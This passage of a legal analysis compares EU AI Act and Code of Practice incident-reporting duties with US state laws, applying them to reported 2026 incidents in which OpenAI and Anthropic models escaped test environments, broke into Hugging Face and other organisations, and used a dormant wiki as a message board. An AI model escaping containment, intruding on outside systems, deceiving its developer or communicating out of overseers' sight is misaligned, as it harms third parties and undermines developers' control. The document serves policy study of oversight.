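The American laws differ from the Code mainly in what triggers a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident in the same way, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The required harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Theft of weights is in one of these three categories, so it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The provider in the example would have to inform the AI Office by 6 March, but might never have to inform California's authorities.

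The fourth category requires no harm, but it applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena apply these criteria to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think the models may have used deception, and that the evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit it. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest criterion to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries. OpenAI therefore arguably had no duty to report the incident under the state laws.

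Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, which authorities often need a report to find out. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm. The Code's breach clause largely avoids the problem, since it is usually easier to establish that someone broke into a computer system than that a model deceived its developer. The Code also requires much more information than the state laws, which according to Arnold and Llerena require little more than the date and a brief summary.

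Arnold and Llerena are less strict about speed than the Code's drafters. They would require rapid reporting only for a small group of the most severe incidents and allow more time for many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. If quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the incident is over. The Code also has providers report in stages, but its initial report has seven items and requires considerably more than a notice. During an attack, a provider may have to leave several of those items largely blank and explain that it does not yet have the information.

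## How has the duty been received, and what happened in the incidents of 2026?

When the Code came out in July 2025, most commentators discussed its Safety and Security chapter as a whole, with incident reporting as one item among many. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went well beyond what AI companies were already doing. act legal similarly considered that Commitment 9 asks for far more than ad hoc reports. The law firm Latham & Watkins thought that the chapter left the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. These views can all be right, since the Code requires a lot of a company once an incident counts as serious but is much vaguer about when one does.

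Industry objections about reporting mostly concerned the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. DLA Piper (2025) noted broad criticism of its undefined or vague terms, which confuse companies trying to set up reporting procedures. The firm was writing about high-risk systems, which share the definition. Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act was general, though it would fit the broad reading of the breach clause well.

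The breach clause itself drew few comments in 2025, mostly law firms' summaries of the five-day deadline. There was therefore little analysis to draw on in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### What companies reported in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into several internal systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The case fits the breach clause well because the models were involved in a successful intrusion into a third party's network. It fits the harms in Article 3(49) less well, so the notification is consistent with the broad reading of the clause. However, the notification is weak evidence that OpenAI accepts that reading, because a company can also report out of caution.

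Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after that disclosure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). On this account, the Code's five-day reporting period began no earlier than 16 July and ended no earlier than 21 July. The tens of thousands of automated actions that Hugging Face counted during the attack did not start that period, because OpenAI did not yet know about them. HSF Kramer adds that an attack with no human attacker is still reportable under data protection law, so the victim may have to file its own report.

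OpenAI's agents occupied the German-language website, a dormant wiki, for two months in the spring of 2026 and used it as a message board, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Commenting on the case on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, took him to mean a report on the wiki incident, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) gives Regnier's remark but does not make clear which incident the report concerned,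 so he may have meant the earlier one on Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is probably right, because it is later and goes through OpenAI's incidents one by one. Outsiders cannot check this because the reports are confidential.

It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumes that the company filed a report but argues that the event does not obviously meet the Act's test. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents posting on an abandoned wiki falls far short of serious harm to property. The breach clause may not apply either, since posting on the wiki hardly amounted to breaking in if anyone was allowed to post. But if the incident did count as a serious breach, OpenAI probably missed the deadline by a wide margin, because Reuters had established that its leadership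 knew of the episode weeks before the company said anything publicly.

Independent researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

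Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to report under EU rules, which goes further than the known facts allow. Even on the researchers' account, the agents sought to exploit a flaw, and a failed attempt is at most a near miss, which signatories do not have to report. On OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report. Euractiv also infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the only incident it reported appears to be the most serious one known. This is plausible, although OpenAI had less to lose by reporting the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already made public.

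Hennis points out that the Code suggests ways of finding such incidents. Measure 3.5 lists methods for monitoring a model after release, including watching public forums and software repositories. Such monitoring might have picked up the agents' activity on a wiki and a software registry. But signatories may choose among the listed methods, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the Code if it used others.

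In May 2026, an attack through TanStack, a compromised open-source software library, affected two OpenAI employees' devices. The attacker took a limited amount of credential material from OpenAI's internal source code repositories, as Sharma recounts in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. Nothing in Sharma's account suggests that a model was involved, so whether the breach clause applied probably depends on what the repositories contained.

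Anthropic's incidents had become public by the end of July. A Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These break-ins resemble the Hugging Face case, so the breach clause should cover them too if they were serious enough. It is less clear what Anthropic told the AI Office. Euronews reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These may contain everything a formal report would, but handing them over does not by itself trigger the Code's follow-up reports every four weeks. There seems to be no public confirmation that Anthropic filed a formal report, though it may have filed one confidentially.

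| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict; probably none |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Independent researchers, 11 September | None by 18 September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | The victim, 16 July | Yes |
| Three organisations accessed by Claude | Summer 2026 | Anthropic, by 31 July | Not publicly confirmed |

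Outsiders were the first to disclose all three incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted against or through someone else's website or network. The Next Web concludes that a reporting duty is weak if it depends on the provider noticing the incident first.

### The Commission's warning and its questions

The Commission first responded in general terms. On 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's first requests for information, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests went to more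 than 30 companies worldwide, so they were not aimed only at companies whose models had broken into systems. MLex (2026) reported that the Commission was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

On 7 September, Regnier warned the industry that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. His warning concerned the quality of reports, and he did not say which incidents the Commission expects to hear about, which companies most needed to know. He also declined to say when OpenAI's report had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether it came "without undue delay".

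When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it called the agents' behaviour a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in ways nobody intended, and said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events. On 16 September it disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. This framework may reveal incidents that fall below the Act's threshold, but OpenAI sets its terms and can change them. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, similarly write that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout, while governments demand change. The EU already has a legal duty to report, but its unclear threshold leaves companies much of that discretion.

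In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after the AI Office had judged their voluntary documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin cites. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation, though the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said, without naming the companies, that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October she had told the scientific panel that advises on the Act that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

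By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had asked both companies for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A complete set of incident reports would already have answered much of this. The first question suggests that the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been.

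The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete reply to a formal request, so such a reply carries more legal risk than a voluntary document. This may partly make up for the vague reporting threshold. A company can argue that an incident was not serious enough to report, but that argument doesn't help if the Commission asks for a list of incidents and the company leaves one out.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not announced any decision by 6 December on whether either company broke the reporting duty.

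All the incidents took place before or around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. But the duty to report was already in force, and a company that had not reported a reportable incident by that date was arguably still breaching that duty afterwards.

### Does the exemption for testing cover a model that escapes?

Any formal case would have to address Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The German think tank cep reads this exemption as covering the Hugging Face break-in, stressing in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. OpenAI has also said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. According to Constantin, the lawyers Euronews consulted in October also thought the exemption put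 testing outside the Act's scope.

The wording largely supports this view. Article 2(8) makes no exception for tests that go wrong, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion. There is also a practical argument for the view, since laboratories test dangerous models to find out what they do, and heavy duties at that stage might discourage testing.

But Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. The break-in affected real servers at Hugging Face, but Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. It is hard to fit an accidental break-in within that definition.

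Under that reading, oddly, a company that planned a supervised test on a real network would lose the exemption, while one that lost control of its model would keep it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act should not create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. His argument relies more on the law's purpose than on its wording, but EU courts give purpose considerable weight.

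The Commission has suggested another way around the exemption. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, in which case the exemption would have ended before the break-ins. It said it would assess each incident separately. But the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that tests a model in its own laboratory is not obviously supplying it to anyone. The Commission's case would be stronger if employees already used the model in their daily work, or if a released model had also been involved in the attack.

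Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. In his view, the risk arises when the technology exists, which may be well before a company releases it.

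Commitment 9 of the Code avoids some of this uncertainty because it applies "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI and Anthropic signed the chapter, so they have promised to report serious incidents that happen before release. However, a voluntary code cannot bring an exempt activity back under the Act, and the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act. If Article 2(8) covers an escape, a signatory that did not report it would have broken its promise, perhaps without legal consequence. Recital 115 of the Act supports the Code's approach because it mentions incidents caused by a model's development. Supporters of the exemption can answer that "development" there means further work on a model that is already on the market.

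Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena are less confident about that incident, finding it "far from clear" that the breach triggered mandatory disclosure under existing incident reporting laws. OpenAI notified the AI Office even though the model was unreleased, which gives Bastians and Herbosch's view some support. But OpenAI could still invoke Article 2(8) if the Commission opens a case.

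A later incident could be harder to bring under the duty. Suppose an unreleased model escapes, copies nothing and spends a month on an abandoned server without disturbing anyone. The provider could argue that Article 2(8) exempts the test, that none of the harms in Article 3(49) occurred and that there was no serious breach. The first argument, if it succeeded, would be enough to avoid the Act altogether. The AI Office might still want to know about the escape, because a model that did no damage may have shown the same weakness in containment as one that broke into a company.

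Uuk suggests that the Act covers such a model as soon as it operates in the real world. That would answer only the first argument, and the provider could still say that the incident was not serious. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested that a case could instead treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then act against poor containment without first proving that the provider had to report the escape, but it would still have to show that Article 2(8) does not exempt the research.
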